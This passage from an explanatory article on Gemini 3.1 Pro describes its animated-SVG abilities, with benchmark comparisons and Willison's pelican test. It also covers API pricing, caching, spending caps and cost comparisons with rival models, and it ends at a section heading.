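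| AI Ultra, Gemini app | Yes, up to 500 prompts a day ($249.99) | Yes, with 20 or 80 times the standard allowance (from $99.99) | Not established; from about $100 in November |
| Free and AI Plus, NotebookLM | No | Not established | Not established |
| AI Pro and Ultra, NotebookLM | Yes | Not established | Not established |

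## What is code-based animation, and how well did it work?

Code-based animation was Google's term for moving pictures that Gemini 3.1 Pro writes as code. The model writes a text file describing shapes and movements instead of generating video frames, and a web browser draws the result. The model could draw charming pictures of odd subjects, and nearly all the files it made from written descriptions opened. It was much less reliable at reproducing professional designs, especially moving ones.

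### How an animated SVG works

The files use a format called SVG, short for Scalable Vector Graphics, which is common for logos, icons and diagrams. A photograph stores a colour for every pixel, while an SVG stores instructions for drawing. This invented example makes a red circle slide from left to right on a web page:

```svg
<svg viewBox="0 0 200 100">
  <circle cx="20" cy="50" r="10" fill="red">
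    <animate attributeName="cx" from="20" to="180" dur="2s" repeatCount="indefinite" />
  </circle>
</svg>
```

1. The first line opens the drawing and sets up a grid 200 units wide and 100 units high.
2. The second line puts a red circle with a radius of 10 units on the grid. Its centre is 20 units from the left (`cx`) and 50 from the top (`cy`).
3. The third line changes `cx` from 20 to 180 over two seconds, then starts again, without end. The browser works out all the positions in between.
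4. The fourth line closes the circle.
5. The fifth line closes the drawing.

The `animate` instruction belongs to SMIL, one of three ways to make an SVG move. The others are CSS, the language that controls the look of web pages, and JavaScript, a programming language. The choice matters for the "website-ready" files that Google promised. *Timing Charts* (Grobler, 2026) explains that JavaScript inside an SVG won't run if the page loads the file as an ordinary image, but CSS and SMIL animations will. SMIL files get long quickly, though, because each instruction changes only one property of one shape.

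An SVG is text, so the model can write an animated one as code, without a separate product. A user could ask for an SVG in the Gemini app or through the API, save the answer as a file and open it in a browser.

### Advantages and limits of the format

Google named two advantages over video: the picture stays sharp at any scale, and the file is very small. In the example, the browser redraws the circle to fit the screen, so the edge never turns blocky. The code has fewer than 200 characters, whereas two seconds of video at 30 frames a second contain 60 pictures.

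People can also edit an SVG by hand. Changing `red` to `blue` recolours the circle, and changing `2s` to `4s` halves its speed. *Code-driven AI illustrations are more useful than images from dedicated image models* (Willison, 2026) points out that users can also open such files in drawing programs like Inkscape. Image models produce flat images, so users can't move one element separately.

The format doesn't work well for photographic detail, because drawing skin or grass would take an enormous number of shapes. Willison thought dedicated image models were still useful for pictures that have to look like photographs.

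The other weakness is mistakes in geometry. The model has to choose every coordinate, and a wrong one doesn't cause an error message. With `to="280"` in the example, the browser would simply draw the circle sliding off the edge of the grid. In a more complicated picture, the same kind of mistake leaves a wing floating beside the bird. Li, Appenzeller and Casado (2026), in *Investing in QuiverAI*, described limbs that merge and objects that collapse. The problem is real, but they had a reason to stress it, because they were announcing an investment in a company that sells a specialist SVG model.

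The model may have no way to detect such mistakes. Willison found in November 2026 that AI Studio did not display SVGs, so the models there could not check their drawings. While making a poster with the newer Gemini 4 Neon, he had to send the model pictures of text that didn't fit its box. Users of 3.1 Pro could do the same, since it accepts images.

Some kinds of movement are also harder than others. *VAnim* (Liang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports that general-purpose language models mostly write animations that shift, turn or resize a whole shape. That is enough for a rolling wheel, but a waving flag has to change its outline. SVG allows this, and Grobler notes that SMIL can animate everything in a file. This is harder because the model must write new coordinates for the curve at each stage of the movement.

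*LiveSVG* (2026) describes a system that avoids the problem by taking the movement from a video model. The system uses Gemini 3.1 Pro in a supporting role, to sort a drawing's shapes into meaningful groups and to filter the candidate videos.

### The other launch demonstrations

Google's launch post included three more demonstrations, all of them programs that the model had written:

- **Complex system synthesis:** The model built a dashboard that follows the International Space Station's orbit, using a public stream of live data.
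- **Interactive design:** It coded a flock of starlings in 3D. Users steer the birds with hand movements, and the music changes as the flock moves.
- **Creative coding:** It designed a modern portfolio website based on the mood of Emily Brontë's novel *Wuthering Heights*.

Google's product page for the model also showed a simulated city with terrain and traffic, and animated SVGs that the model had made from static ones.

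These examples show that 3.1 Pro could produce work like this at least once. The starling example is the most impressive because the graphics, hand tracking and sound all have to work together. But Google picked the examples and did not say in its post how many attempts they took or how much help the model had, so a developer could not tell from them how often a similar request would succeed.

### Willison's pelican test

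Willison tests new models with the same request, "Generate an SVG of a pelican riding a bicycle". The model has to fit a bird's body to a machine made for people, and put the legs, frame and wheels in the right places without seeing them.

On launch day, Willison gave this prompt to Gemini 3.1 Pro in AI Studio. The model thought for 323.9 seconds before producing the drawing. Through the API, that thinking would have cost money too. Some of the wait was probably due to launch-day demand, since the model also took 104 seconds to answer "hi".

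The result was a white pelican in a baseball cap and green scarf, riding a red bicycle past green hills. Willison was pleased that the legs were clearly on either side of the frame, and called the fish in the bicycle's basket "a nice touch". He also liked a comment in the code that identified one shape as the black wingtip feathers. Such comments make a file much easier to edit by hand.

He then tried a longer, more detailed prompt. The model drew a realistic brown pelican with patterned feathers, and its code comments named the breeding-season colours of the bird's pouch and neck. The bicycle was plainer and the background was empty.

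Both drawings were static, so the test provides little evidence about animation. For animation, Willison pointed to a video from Jeff Dean, who leads Gemini at Google. It showed an animated pelican on a bicycle, along with a frog on a penny-farthing, a giraffe in a tiny car, an ostrich on roller skates, a turtle on a skateboard and a dachshund driving a stretch limousine.

The other animals matter because the pelican test is famous enough for AI companies to train for it. *What happens if AI labs train for pelicans riding bicycles?* (Willison, 2025) argues that a company that did so would get caught, because Willison would try other creatures and vehicles and find that they looked worse. Dean's video is some evidence against such narrow training, but it is weaker than an outsider's test because Google chose which animals to include.

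A proper check takes many more drawings. *Are AI labs pelicanmaxxing?* (Willison, 2026) recommended one by Dylan Castillo, who combined eight animals with six vehicles and ran each of the 48 prompts three times on seven models, for a total of 1,008 drawings. The Google model he tested was Gemini 3.5 Flash, so the results are not conclusive for 3.1 Pro.

Tom Gally had earlier tried 30 requests in the same style on nine models, including "an octopus operating a pipe organ". Willison judged that Gemini 3 Pro had drawn the best steam engine of the group (*LLM SVG Generation Benchmark*, 2025), three months before 3.1 Pro came out. Gally's 2026 site, *Pelican-bicycle alternatives*, shows the octopus drawn by six later models, which took between 96 seconds and more than 12 minutes, so 3.1 Pro was not the only model with long waits for a drawing.

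### Comparisons with other models

*Graphic-Design-Bench* (Deganutti, Hirsch and colleagues, 2026) is a larger and more controlled test. Models had to recreate 300 SVGs from professional design templates, first from a written description and then from a picture. The test also included 50 short animations in Lottie, another text format that stores shapes and movements. The table gives the share of files that worked, followed by their similarity to the original, where 1 means identical.

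| Task | Gemini 3.1 | GPT-5.4 | Claude Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| SVG from a description | 97.7%; 0.723 | 100%; 0.733 | 97.0%; 0.724 |
| SVG from a picture | 84.0%; 0.695 | 100%; 0.918 | 100%; 0.744 |
| Animation from a description | 100%; 0.362 | 98%; 0.242 | 60%; 0.324 |
| Animation from a description and a picture | 66%; 0.381 | 96%; 0.598 | 82%; 0.486 |

The animation results are for Gemini 3.1 Pro. For the SVG tasks, Deganutti and colleagues reported results for whichever Gemini 3.1 model did best, so those figures may be for the cheaper Flash-Lite.

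Given only a description, the three companies' models performed almost equally on SVGs, and Gemini 3.1 Pro was the best at animation. Pictures helped GPT-5.4 a great deal but made Gemini less reliable. On complex SVGs, Gemini's output was often cut short, and a file without its ending may not open. The test may have put Gemini at a disadvantage here, because Deganutti and colleagues set the temperature to 0, against Google's advice to leave it at the default.

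Similarity scores can also be low for a good drawing, because a description leaves many choices open and the result may differ from the designer's. But some outputs were clearly wrong. In one example, all three models failed to make the background black as instructed. In another, where the original animation was a pointing hand with blue sparks, GPT-5.4 drew a distorted hand that didn't move, Claude drew a moving cursor with no hand, and Gemini's file didn't work. Deganutti and colleagues classed both animation tasks as unsolved, meaning that even the best model fell well short of what a designer could use.

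Gemini did better at repairing SVG code. When Deganutti and colleagues damaged files, the best Gemini 3.1 model scored 0.932 for restoring them, against 0.793 for GPT-5.4. Both models struggled with instructions that combined several changes, such as rotating and resizing a shape.

Liang and colleagues tested animated SVGs directly, but with the previous model, Gemini 3 Pro. They gave it existing drawings and instructions for animating them, from a test set of 1,000 animations. Gemini produced a working file 86.2% of the time, compared with 88.5% for GPT-5.2. It scored slightly higher than GPT-5.2 for following the instructions (0.243 compared with 0.234). The researchers' system, VAnim, scored 0.281 and never produced a broken file. They trained VAnim using the same software that did the scoring, which probably raised its score but doesn't affect the comparison between Gemini and GPT.

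Gemini 3 Pro was also close to the best at static drawing. On the text-to-SVG part of *VectorGym* (2026), it scored 69.92, between GPT-5.1 at 70.68 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 at 69.19. Google's launch post included no SVG score, so it is hard to tell how much 3.1 Pro improved on 3 Pro.

Automatic scores can also miss the mistakes that people notice first. In *SVG-Score*, Cipriano, Zini and colleagues (2026) altered a number or a position in the accurate captions of 200 SVGs. CLIPScore, a common measure of how well a picture matches a text, barely changed, so it could give a three-legged pelican nearly the same score as a normal one. They also trained a judge on human ratings and used it to compare 16 systems on 1,616 captions. Claude Sonnet 5 came first with 3.99 out of 5. Gemini 3 Flash, the only Google model in the comparison, scored 3.42.

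Votes by people avoid this problem, and one set included Gemini 3.1 Pro. BestHub's *Why a16z Invested $8.3M in AI‑Generated SVGs* reported SVG ratings from Design Arena, a site that ranks AI models on design. Arrow 1.0, QuiverAI's specialist SVG model, scored 1583 and Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 1421. Under the usual Elo formula, people would prefer Arrow's drawing about 72% of the time.

General-purpose models improved quickly after that. Willison wrote in November that those released in the second half of 2026 tended to be much better at visual design than their predecessors. By then, Google had a stronger model for SVGs, Gemini 4 Neon, which made his poster.

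## How is an API request priced?

Google charges for Gemini 3.1 Pro requests by the token. At Standard rates, input costs $2 per million tokens and output costs $12 when the prompt has up to 200,000 tokens. For longer prompts, the rates are $4 and $18. An ordinary request costs a few cents, but one with a very long document can cost more than a dollar. Developers who can wait for the answer pay half these rates.

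### The price list

Google listed the following Gemini API prices on 11 October 2026, in US dollars per million tokens. The storage price is per million tokens per hour.

| Service | Prompt length | Input | Output, including thinking | Cached input | Cache storage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | Up to 200,000 tokens | $2.00 | $12.00 | $0.20 | $4.50 |
| Standard | Over 200,000 tokens | $4.00 | $18.00 | $0.40 | $4.50 |
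| Batch and Flex | Up to 200,000 tokens | $1.00 | $6.00 | $0.20 | $4.50 |
| Batch and Flex | Over 200,000 tokens | $2.00 | $9.00 | $0.40 | $4.50 |
| Priority | Up to 200,000 tokens | $3.60 | $21.60 | $0.36 | $8.10 |
| Priority | Over 200,000 tokens | $7.20 | $32.40 | $0.72 | $8.10 |

Input is everything the developer sends, including instructions, files and earlier messages in the conversation. Text, images, audio and video cost the same per token, so an image at the default resolution (1,120 tokens) costs about a fifth of a cent. Cached input is material that Google has kept from an earlier request.

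The prices did not change between launch and October. The Decoder's *Google releases Gemini 3.1 Pro with improved reasoning capabilities* gave the same Standard and caching rates in February and noted that they matched Gemini 3 Pro's. Google listed the same prices for all four services in May. Google Cloud's *Cost of building and deploying AI models in Agent Platform* listed the same input and output prices for Vertex AI in August, but no cached-input price for Batch or Flex.

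Google doesn't charge for requests that fail with an error. According to Google's *Billing*, they still count against the developer's quota.

### The 200,000-token threshold

By Google's rule of thumb, 200,000 tokens are 120,000 to 160,000 English words. About 178 images at the default resolution also reach the threshold.

Google charges the higher rate on all tokens in a prompt over the threshold, not just the excess. Google Cloud states this explicitly and applies the higher rate to output too. The Gemini API price list is less explicit, but it also sets both input and output rates by prompt length.

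The price jumps when the input exceeds 200,000 tokens. A request with 200,000 tokens of input and 5,000 of output costs $0.46, but adding one more input token raises the price to $0.89. A developer with a 210,000-token prompt can therefore halve the bill by cutting about 5% of the text. Google lets developers count a prompt's tokens for free before sending it.

Only input counts toward the threshold, so a long answer can't push a request over it. But a conversation can cross it gradually, because each new request includes the earlier messages. Cached material counts too. Google's *Context caching* explains that the model treats it as the beginning of the prompt.

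### Some worked bills

Suppose a developer sends a contract of 20,000 tokens and the model generates 3,000 tokens of output. At Standard rates, the calculation is:

- Input: 20,000 × $2 ÷ 1,000,000 = $0.04
- Output: 3,000 × $12 ÷ 1,000,000 = $0.036
- Total: $0.076

The table compares this with a 300,000-token document, sent either whole or in two halves.

| Request | Standard | Batch or Flex | Priority |
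|---|---|---|---|
| 20,000 tokens in, 3,000 out | $0.076 | $0.038 | $0.137 |
| 300,000 tokens in, 5,000 out | $1.29 | $0.645 | $2.322 |
| The same document in two halves, each with 150,000 tokens in and 2,500 out | $0.66 | $0.33 | $1.188 |

Splitting the document almost halves the Standard price because each half is below the threshold. But the model then never processes the whole document at once, so it can't detect contradictions between clauses near the beginning and clauses near the end. For a few cents more, the developer could request a summary of each half and compare the summaries in a third request, but the summaries might leave out the conflicting clauses.

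Splitting works better for jobs such as listing every date in a document, where the halves don't depend on each other. It might also improve the result, because the model was much worse at finding items in a very full context window.

Batch is the better way to save for a developer who can wait. Processing the whole document costs $0.645, slightly less than processing the two halves at Standard rates.

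The largest request the model accepts, with a full context window and the maximum output, would cost about $5.37 at Standard rates.

### How thinking tokens raise the bill

The output in these examples includes thinking tokens, which can cost far more than the answer. Suppose a developer sends a 2,000-token question and receives a 500-token answer, about 300 to 400 words. The question would cost $0.004 and the answer $0.006, or one cent together. If the model also generated 8,000 thinking tokens, they would add $0.096, bringing the total to $0.106, more than ten times the cost of the visible text.

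The API can return a summary of the model's reasoning, but Google charges for the full reasoning, according to a post in the Google developer forum thread *Pricing for Gemini 2.5 API*. Developers therefore can't use the summary to estimate how much reasoning they'll be charged for.

The usage figures returned with each response are a better guide. *Class GoogleGenAiTokenUsage*, documentation for LangChain4j, a programming library that works with Gemini, specifies that the output count excludes thinking tokens. A program that multiplies only the output count by the output price will therefore underestimate the bill.

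Users of other Gemini models have reported high charges for thinking tokens. In *Gemini-3-flash-preview*, a developer who used Gemini 3 Flash to transcribe images reported a bill about 50 times higher than expected, and blamed thinking tokens that an outdated Google software library didn't report. In *Question about requesting thoughts in response*, thinking made up about 70% of what a developer paid to use Gemini 2.5 Pro. These cases don't give a typical figure for 3.1 Pro, because the amount of thinking varies with the model and the task.

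A limit on output tokens keeps the cost down but can cut the answer short. The developer transcribing images set a limit of 2,048 tokens and got only about 80 tokens of text, because the limit also covered thinking. With 3.1 Pro, the same limit would keep the output cost to about 2.5 cents. For simple tasks, a lower thinking level is probably a safer way to save money.

### When to choose Batch, Flex or Priority

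Standard and Batch are the older services. Google added Flex and Priority to the Gemini API on 2 April 2026, six weeks after 3.1 Pro came out (Loher and Harrirou, 2026, *New ways to balance cost and reliability in the Gemini API*). The waiting times below come from Google's *Flex inference*.

| Service | Price for 3.1 Pro | Waiting time | Best for |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | Full price | Seconds to minutes | Testing and most programs with a user waiting |
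| Flex | Half | Target of 1 to 15 minutes | Background work with several steps |
| Batch | Half | Up to 24 hours | Large numbers of separate requests |
| Priority | 80% more | Seconds | Urgent requests, such as live customer support |

With Batch, a developer submits a file of requests and checks back later for the results. This suits a company that wants to classify 10,000 old support emails overnight, but not an agent that needs each answer before it can ask the next question, because ten such steps could take ten days.

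Flex costs the same as Batch but works like an ordinary request, with the program waiting for the reply. The same ten steps would take at most two and a half hours if Google met its target. Google runs Flex on spare capacity and can drop requests when demand is high, so the program must be able to retry.

At busy times, Google would delay or drop other requests before Priority ones. Priority adds about six cents to the price of the 20,000-token contract. That may be worthwhile when a customer is waiting, but it makes little sense for background work.

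When Google introduced Priority, it restricted the service to customers in its two highest usage tiers. Loher and Harrirou say that when developers exceed their Priority limit, Google moves the extra requests to Standard, so developers still get an answer. The response shows which service handled the request, so developers can check what they are paying for.

### When caching saves money

Many programs repeatedly send the same material, such as a manual that customers ask questions about. Context caching lets Google reuse material it has already processed and cuts the Standard price of that input by 90%.

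Google also caches some input automatically, which it calls implicit caching. With 3.1 Pro, this needs at least 4,096 tokens of input and doesn't guarantee a saving. Developers can improve their chances by putting shared material at the start of the prompt and sending similar requests close together. Implicit caching has no storage charge, according to Google Cloud's *context cache overview*.

Explicit caching guarantees the lower rate, but the developer has to create the cache and pay for storage. Each time a request reuses a 300,000-token document, the cached input costs $0.12 instead of $1.20, a saving of $1.08. Storage costs $1.35 an hour, so a cache kept for one hour saves money if requests reuse it at least twice.

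On Vertex AI, Google also charges the normal input price for creating the cache, which is $1.20 here. This doesn't change the conclusion, because the developer would have paid $1.20 for the first request anyway. Without caching, the input for three requests about the document costs $3.60. With caching it costs $2.91:

- Creating the cache: $1.20
- One hour of storage: $1.35
- Three requests at $0.12 each: $0.36

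It is less clear whether the Gemini API charges for creating a cache. In *This is a question about explicit caching*, a developer couldn't tell from Google's documents but mentioned that another user had reported seeing no such charge on their bill. If there is no charge, caching starts saving money with the second request.

The storage time matters more than this uncertainty. Google charges for storage by how long it keeps the cache, which is one hour by default, but developers can choose any duration. Storing the 300,000-token document for five minutes costs about 11 cents, so reusing it once is enough to save money. Storing it for a full day costs $32.40, even if nobody uses the cache overnight.

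Caching also saves less on prompts below the 200,000-token threshold, at $1.80 per million tokens for each reuse instead of $3.60. Storage costs the same, so it takes three reuses in an hour to save money.

Combining explicit caching with Batch makes even less sense. Google doesn't halve the cached rate for Batch, so each reuse of the 300,000-token document saves only $0.48. A Batch job can also take up to 24 hours, so a one-hour cache may expire before the job finishes.

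### What Google Search and other tools cost

Google charges for grounding with Google Search separately from tokens. The October price list includes 5,000 free search requests a month, shared across all Gemini 3 and newer models. After that, Google charges $14 per 1,000 requests.

The model may search several times to answer one prompt, and every search counts. If a program sends 10,000 prompts in a month and each leads to three searches, the developer pays for 25,000 of the 30,000 searches, or $350.

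The free allowance may have been larger earlier in the year. Google's May list described the allowance for Standard requests as 5,000 *prompts* a month. Under that wording, half the prompts in the same example would have been free and the bill would have been $210. But the May list already used the word "requests" for Batch and Flex, so Google may only have clarified an existing rule.

Search grounding costs little when used occasionally, but with frequent use it can cost more than the tokens. Google Cloud doesn't charge for the input tokens that a search adds.

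Other tools have different terms:

- **Google Maps:** the same price and size of free allowance as Google Search.
- **URL context:** no separate fee, but the text of the web pages counts as input.
- **Code execution:** no fee for running the code. The code and its results count as output when the model produces them, and as input when it uses them in later steps.

### What developers could use for free

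The API had no free tier for 3.1 Pro, but developers could try the model for free in AI Studio. By October, they could also test grounding with Google Search there.

AI Studio was free until a developer linked a paid API key to get paid features. Google then charged for anything the developer did in AI Studio with that key. Developers with both free and paid projects could switch between them, so they needed to check which key they had selected.

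The free and paid services also differ in privacy, because Google uses content from the free service, but not the paid one, to improve its products. In AI Studio, developers get the paid terms if at least one of their API projects has billing enabled.

New Google Cloud customers receive a $300 welcome credit, but since March 2026 they haven't been able to spend it on the Gemini API. On 23 March, Google also began requiring some new customers to pay in advance. The minimum payment was $10 in April and $5 by 22 October. Five dollars pays for about 65 requests like the 20,000-token contract. Unused credit expires after a year. If the balance reaches zero, every API key on the billing account stops working until the customer adds credit.

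### Spending caps

On 16 March 2026, Google announced monthly limits on how much each customer could spend on the Gemini API. *Giving you more transparency and control over your Gemini API costs* (Stephen and Babar, 2026) describes the limits as part of a system for managing demand and giving customers fair access. Google began enforcing them on 1 April, according to Change Radar's *Google API Changes & Updates*, a log of changes to Google's documents.

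The cap depends on the customer's usage tier:

| Usage tier | How to qualify | Monthly cap |
|---|---|---|
| Tier 1 | Link an active billing account | $250 |
| Tier 2 | Pay $100 in total and wait 3 days after the first payment | $2,000 |
| Tier 3 | Pay $1,000 in total and wait 30 days after the first payment | $20,000 to $100,000 or more |

The cap applies to the whole billing account, so a company can't avoid it by creating more projects. When the account reaches its cap, Google pauses the Gemini API for all linked projects until the first of the next month.

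For someone working with long documents, $250 buys about 193 Standard requests with 300,000 input tokens and 5,000 output tokens each. Most serious users would soon leave Tier 1, because Google upgrades accounts automatically. The Tier 2 cap could be a bigger problem for a fast-growing new business, which has to wait 30 days for Tier 3 however much it pays. Until then, $2,000 a month covers about 1,550 of these requests.

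Some customers disliked the caps. Donald, in *Why "[Billing Update] Gemini API usage tier updates and billing caps starting Apr 2026"*, asked on Google's forum why the company couldn't simply charge customers and let them pay. The objection is reasonable for a business that depends on the API, since a pause of several days could cost it more than the extra usage. But caps also protect customers from huge bills caused by a programming error or a stolen key. PPC Land's *Google finally adds Gemini API spend caps after billing chaos hit devs* presented the change as overdue.

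Google's *Billing* guide described the caps as fixed in April, but by 22 October customers could request an increase.

Developers can also set a lower monthly cap for each project in AI Studio, to help keep an experiment from using up a finished product's budget. Spending can exceed a project cap because billing data can arrive about ten minutes late, and Google charges for anything spent in the meantime. Sending 100 of the long requests in those ten minutes would add $129 to the bill. Batch jobs and long agent sessions can also exceed the cap.

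## Was it cheap compared with other models?

Gemini 3.1 Pro was cheap for a leading model when it came out. Google charged less than half as much per token as Anthropic did for Claude Opus 4.6, and 3.1 Pro also used fewer tokens than its rivals on some tests. It did worse on office work, where a model that cost less to run beat it. Google kept the price the same as better models came out. By December 2026, developers could get Gemini 4 Hydrogen for about 30% less, and it scored higher on Google's favourite launch benchmark.

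### List prices at launch

The table gives prices in US dollars per million tokens for prompts of up to 200,000 tokens. The last column shows the cost of one job with 100,000 tokens of input, about the length of a novel, and 10,000 tokens of output.

| Model | Input | Output | Cost of the job |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | $2.00 | $12.00 | $0.32 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | $2.00 | $12.00 | $0.32 |
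| Gemini 2.5 Pro | $1.25 | $10.00 | $0.225 |
| GPT-5.2 | $1.75 | $14.00 | $0.315 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | $5.00 | $25.00 | $0.75 |

The Gemini 2.5 Pro prices come from CostBench's *All Google Gemini API Plans & Pricing* (2026). The prices for OpenAI's GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6 come from Aigazine's *Gemini 3.1 Pro tops Intelligence Index at 56M tokens*, and AlgeriaTech's *A Frontier Model That Finally Wins on Both Score and Price* gives the same figures for Opus. Willison also wrote on launch day that 3.1 Pro was less than half the price of Opus, with very similar benchmark scores.

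Google had raised its prices with the previous model, Gemini 3 Pro, which cost 60% more than 2.5 Pro for input and 20% more for output. Gemini 3.1 Pro kept the same prices as 3 Pro, so a developer who moved straight from 2.5 Pro to 3.1 Pro paid about 42% more for the job in the table.

GPT-5.2 and 3.1 Pro were close in price, and which was cheaper depended on the job. GPT-5.2 had a lower input price but a higher output price, so the two cost the same when a request had eight times as much input as output. GPT-5.2 was slightly cheaper for summarising long documents, and 3.1 Pro was cheaper for writing long programs from short instructions. OpenAI's later GPT-5.4 cost more than 3.1 Pro for both input and output, at $2.50 and $15 respectively.

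### Why price per token is not price per task

Comparing list prices is reliable only if models use the same number of tokens for the same task, which reasoning models rarely do. *Tiered Super-Moore's Law* (2026), a study of the language model market, warns that hidden reasoning tokens complicate comparisons of companies' prices per million tokens.

Models also fail at different rates. A developer who can recognise a wrong answer and try again pays, on average, the cost of one attempt divided by the share of attempts that succeed. Suppose model A charges $12 per million output tokens, uses 10,000 tokens per attempt and succeeds 80% of the time. Model B charges $6, uses 30,000 tokens and succeeds 60% of the time. Ignoring input:

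- Model A: $0.12 per attempt ÷ 0.8 = $0.15 per success
- Model B: $0.18 per attempt ÷ 0.6 = $0.30 per success

Model B is half the price per token and twice the price per success.

Gemini 3.5 Flash, which came out after 3.1 Pro, costs 25% less per token for both input and output. But *Gemini 3.5 Flash Pairs Smarts With Speed* reports that Artificial Analysis paid more to run its tests on 3.5 Flash than on 3.1 Pro, so 3.5 Flash must have used at least roughly a third more tokens.

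### What Artificial Analysis paid

Artificial Analysis measures this directly by adding up what it costs to put each model through its Intelligence Index, which at the time combined ten benchmarks. *Gemini Takes the Lead* gives the scores and costs from February:

| Model and reasoning setting | Index score | Cost of the whole index |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 57 | $892 |
| Claude Opus 4.6, max | 53 | $2,486 |
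| GPT-5.2, xhigh | 51 | $2,304 |
| GLM-5 | 50 | $547 |

List prices can be a poor guide to total cost. GPT-5.2's prices were close to Google's, but the index cost 2.6 times as much to run on it as on 3.1 Pro. According to The Decoder's *Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview tops Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index*, GPT-5.2 used 130 million tokens and 3.1 Pro used 57 million. At each model's output price, those tokens cost about $1,820 and $684, which is most of the total in both cases.

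The comparison somewhat favors Google, because Artificial Analysis ran the two expensive rivals at settings that produce a lot of reasoning. A developer could pay less for either by choosing a lower setting, but would probably get a lower score.

Google also improved the model without making it much more expensive to run. Artificial Analysis found that 3.1 Pro used only about 2% more tokens than Gemini 3 Pro and cost $72 more to run on its index. Gemini 3 Pro had higher list prices than 2.5 Pro but needed fewer tokens, so it cost only 12% more to run on the index (Artificial Analysis, 2025).

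GLM-5, an open-weights model that anyone can download and run on their own hardware, was the best bargain in the table. It scored seven points lower than 3.1 Pro but cost about 40% less to test.

### Cost per puzzle on ARC-AGI-2

ARC-AGI-2, the set of visual puzzles that Google led with at launch, also has a published cost per task. ARC Prize, the organisation behind the benchmark, plots cost against score because it considers efficiency part of intelligence, according to its *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard*.

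Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 77.1% at $0.96 per task. Claude Opus 4.6, on its high reasoning setting, scored 69.2% at $3.47. Dividing the cost per task by the success rate gives about $1.25 per solved puzzle for Gemini and $5.01 for Opus, about four times as much.

That comparison also depends on the setting. The blogger thezvi noted in *Gemini 3.1 Pro Aces Benchmarks, I Suppose* that another Opus 4.6 result was in the mid-60s at a cost only modestly above Gemini's. Gemini still scored higher and cost less, but by much smaller margins. ARC Prize's charts often show this pattern, with each increase in thinking time adding less to a model's score.

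Deep Think, Google's mode for especially hard problems, scored 85% at $13.62 per task. That is eight percentage points more than 3.1 Pro at 14 times the cost, which could be worthwhile for a research problem that 3.1 Pro can't solve, but not for routine use.

### Where the low price helped less

Gemini 3.1 Pro did worse on GDPval-AA, Artificial Analysis's test of office work. It scored 40%, against 57% for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and 45% for GLM-5. It also ranked behind Opus 4.6 on the test's Elo scale. Under the usual Elo formula, the Elo gap between Gemini and Sonnet 4.6 means a judge would prefer Gemini's work about 14% of the time.

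GLM-5 beat 3.1 Pro here and was also cheaper to run on the full index. A company choosing a model for office work on price alone had a good reason to consider other models.

Correcting poor answers also costs money that doesn't appear on Google's bill. The job in the first table costs 43 cents less with 3.1 Pro than with Opus 4.6, a saving that covers about 39 seconds of an employee's time at $40 an hour. If Gemini's answer takes a minute longer to correct than Opus's, the company loses money by choosing the cheaper model.

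Mistakes that are hard to spot make this worse. In The Decoder's own fact-checking test, 3.1 Pro verified only about a quarter of the statements, far fewer than Opus 4.6 or GPT-5.2 and also fewer than Gemini 3 Pro. These were initial results from one newsroom, so they are weaker evidence than GDPval-AA.

Gemini 3.1 Pro cost the same as Gemini 3 Pro but was much less likely to guess wrongly when it didn't know an answer. Artificial Analysis found that the rate fell from 88% to 50% on a test of factual knowledge. People still had to check the answers.

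### Google's prices in December 2026

By December, Google's newer models were among 3.1 Pro's closest competitors on price. The table uses Google Cloud's Standard prices for its global endpoint. It assumes the same number of tokens for every model and includes a second job with 300,000 input tokens to show the effect of a long prompt.

| Model | Input | Output | 100,000 in, 10,000 out | 300,000 in, 10,000 out |
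|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.8 Flash, until 31 December | $0.75 | $3.75 | $0.113 | $0.263 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash, from 1 January 2027 | $1.50 | $7.50 | $0.225 | $0.525 |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | $1.50 | $7.50 | $0.225 | $0.525 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | $2.00 ($4.00 for long prompts) | $12.00 ($18.00 for long prompts) | $0.32 | $1.38 |
| Gemini 4 Neon | $3.00 | $15.00 | $0.45 | $1.05 |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | $4.00 | $20.00 | $0.60 | $1.40 |

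Google lists one rate for each Gemini 4 model, whatever the length of the prompt. The page has a general note about "long context rates" above 200,000 tokens, but the Gemini 4 price tables contain none. Neon is therefore 41% more expensive than 3.1 Pro for the shorter job but 24% cheaper for the longer one. Carbon costs almost twice as much as 3.1 Pro for the shorter job but only two cents more for the longer one.

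Splitting the long document in half would lower 3.1 Pro's price to $0.72, which is less than Neon's, but Neon is cheaper for work that needs the whole document at once.

Hydrogen is the clearest improvement on 3.1 Pro's price. It costs 30% less for the shorter job and scores 92.5% on ARC-AGI-2, compared with 3.1 Pro's 77.1%, according to ARC Prize's *Results*. It would have to generate more than 22,000 output tokens on that job, over twice the assumed number, to cost as much as 3.1 Pro. Hydrogen also has a free tier in the API, which 3.1 Pro never had, according to Releasebot's *Gemini API Updates & Release Notes* (2026), a copy of Google's announcements.

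Gemini 3.8 Flash is cheaper still, at about a third of 3.1 Pro's price until the end of December. When the discount ends on 1 January, it will cost the same as Hydrogen. In early September, Fortune's *Google shipped four Gemini Flash models in 106 days* (2026) described it as Google's best performer on the Artificial Analysis index, which put it ahead of 3.1 Pro. It ranked only tenth among all companies' models.

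Google offered Carbon at an introductory half price until 30 November, so the shorter job cost $0.30, slightly less than with 3.1 Pro. From 1 December the same job cost $0.60, making Carbon more expensive than 3.1 Pro.

Carbon and Gemini 4 Argon have the same list price, but Google warned that Carbon can use more thinking tokens on complex tasks. In a November comparison, Artificial Analysis found that Neon scored slightly higher than Carbon and cost about 17% less per task.

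Batch, Flex and Priority change the input and output prices of all these models in the same proportion, so the choice of service doesn't change which model is cheapest. Caching affects the comparison more, because Neon's cached input costs $0.15 per million tokens, less than the $0.20 for short prompts with 3.1 Pro, even though Neon's ordinary input costs more. If 90,000 of the 100,000 input tokens were already in the cache, the shorter job would cost about $0.19 with Neon and $0.16 with 3.1 Pro, before any storage charge. From 12 January 2027, Google will also charge for putting material into the cache with Neon or Hydrogen.

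Gemini 3.1 Pro is available only through the global endpoint. Companies that can't use that endpoint can get the Gemini 4 models at other endpoints for 10% more.

### Why an unchanged price became expensive

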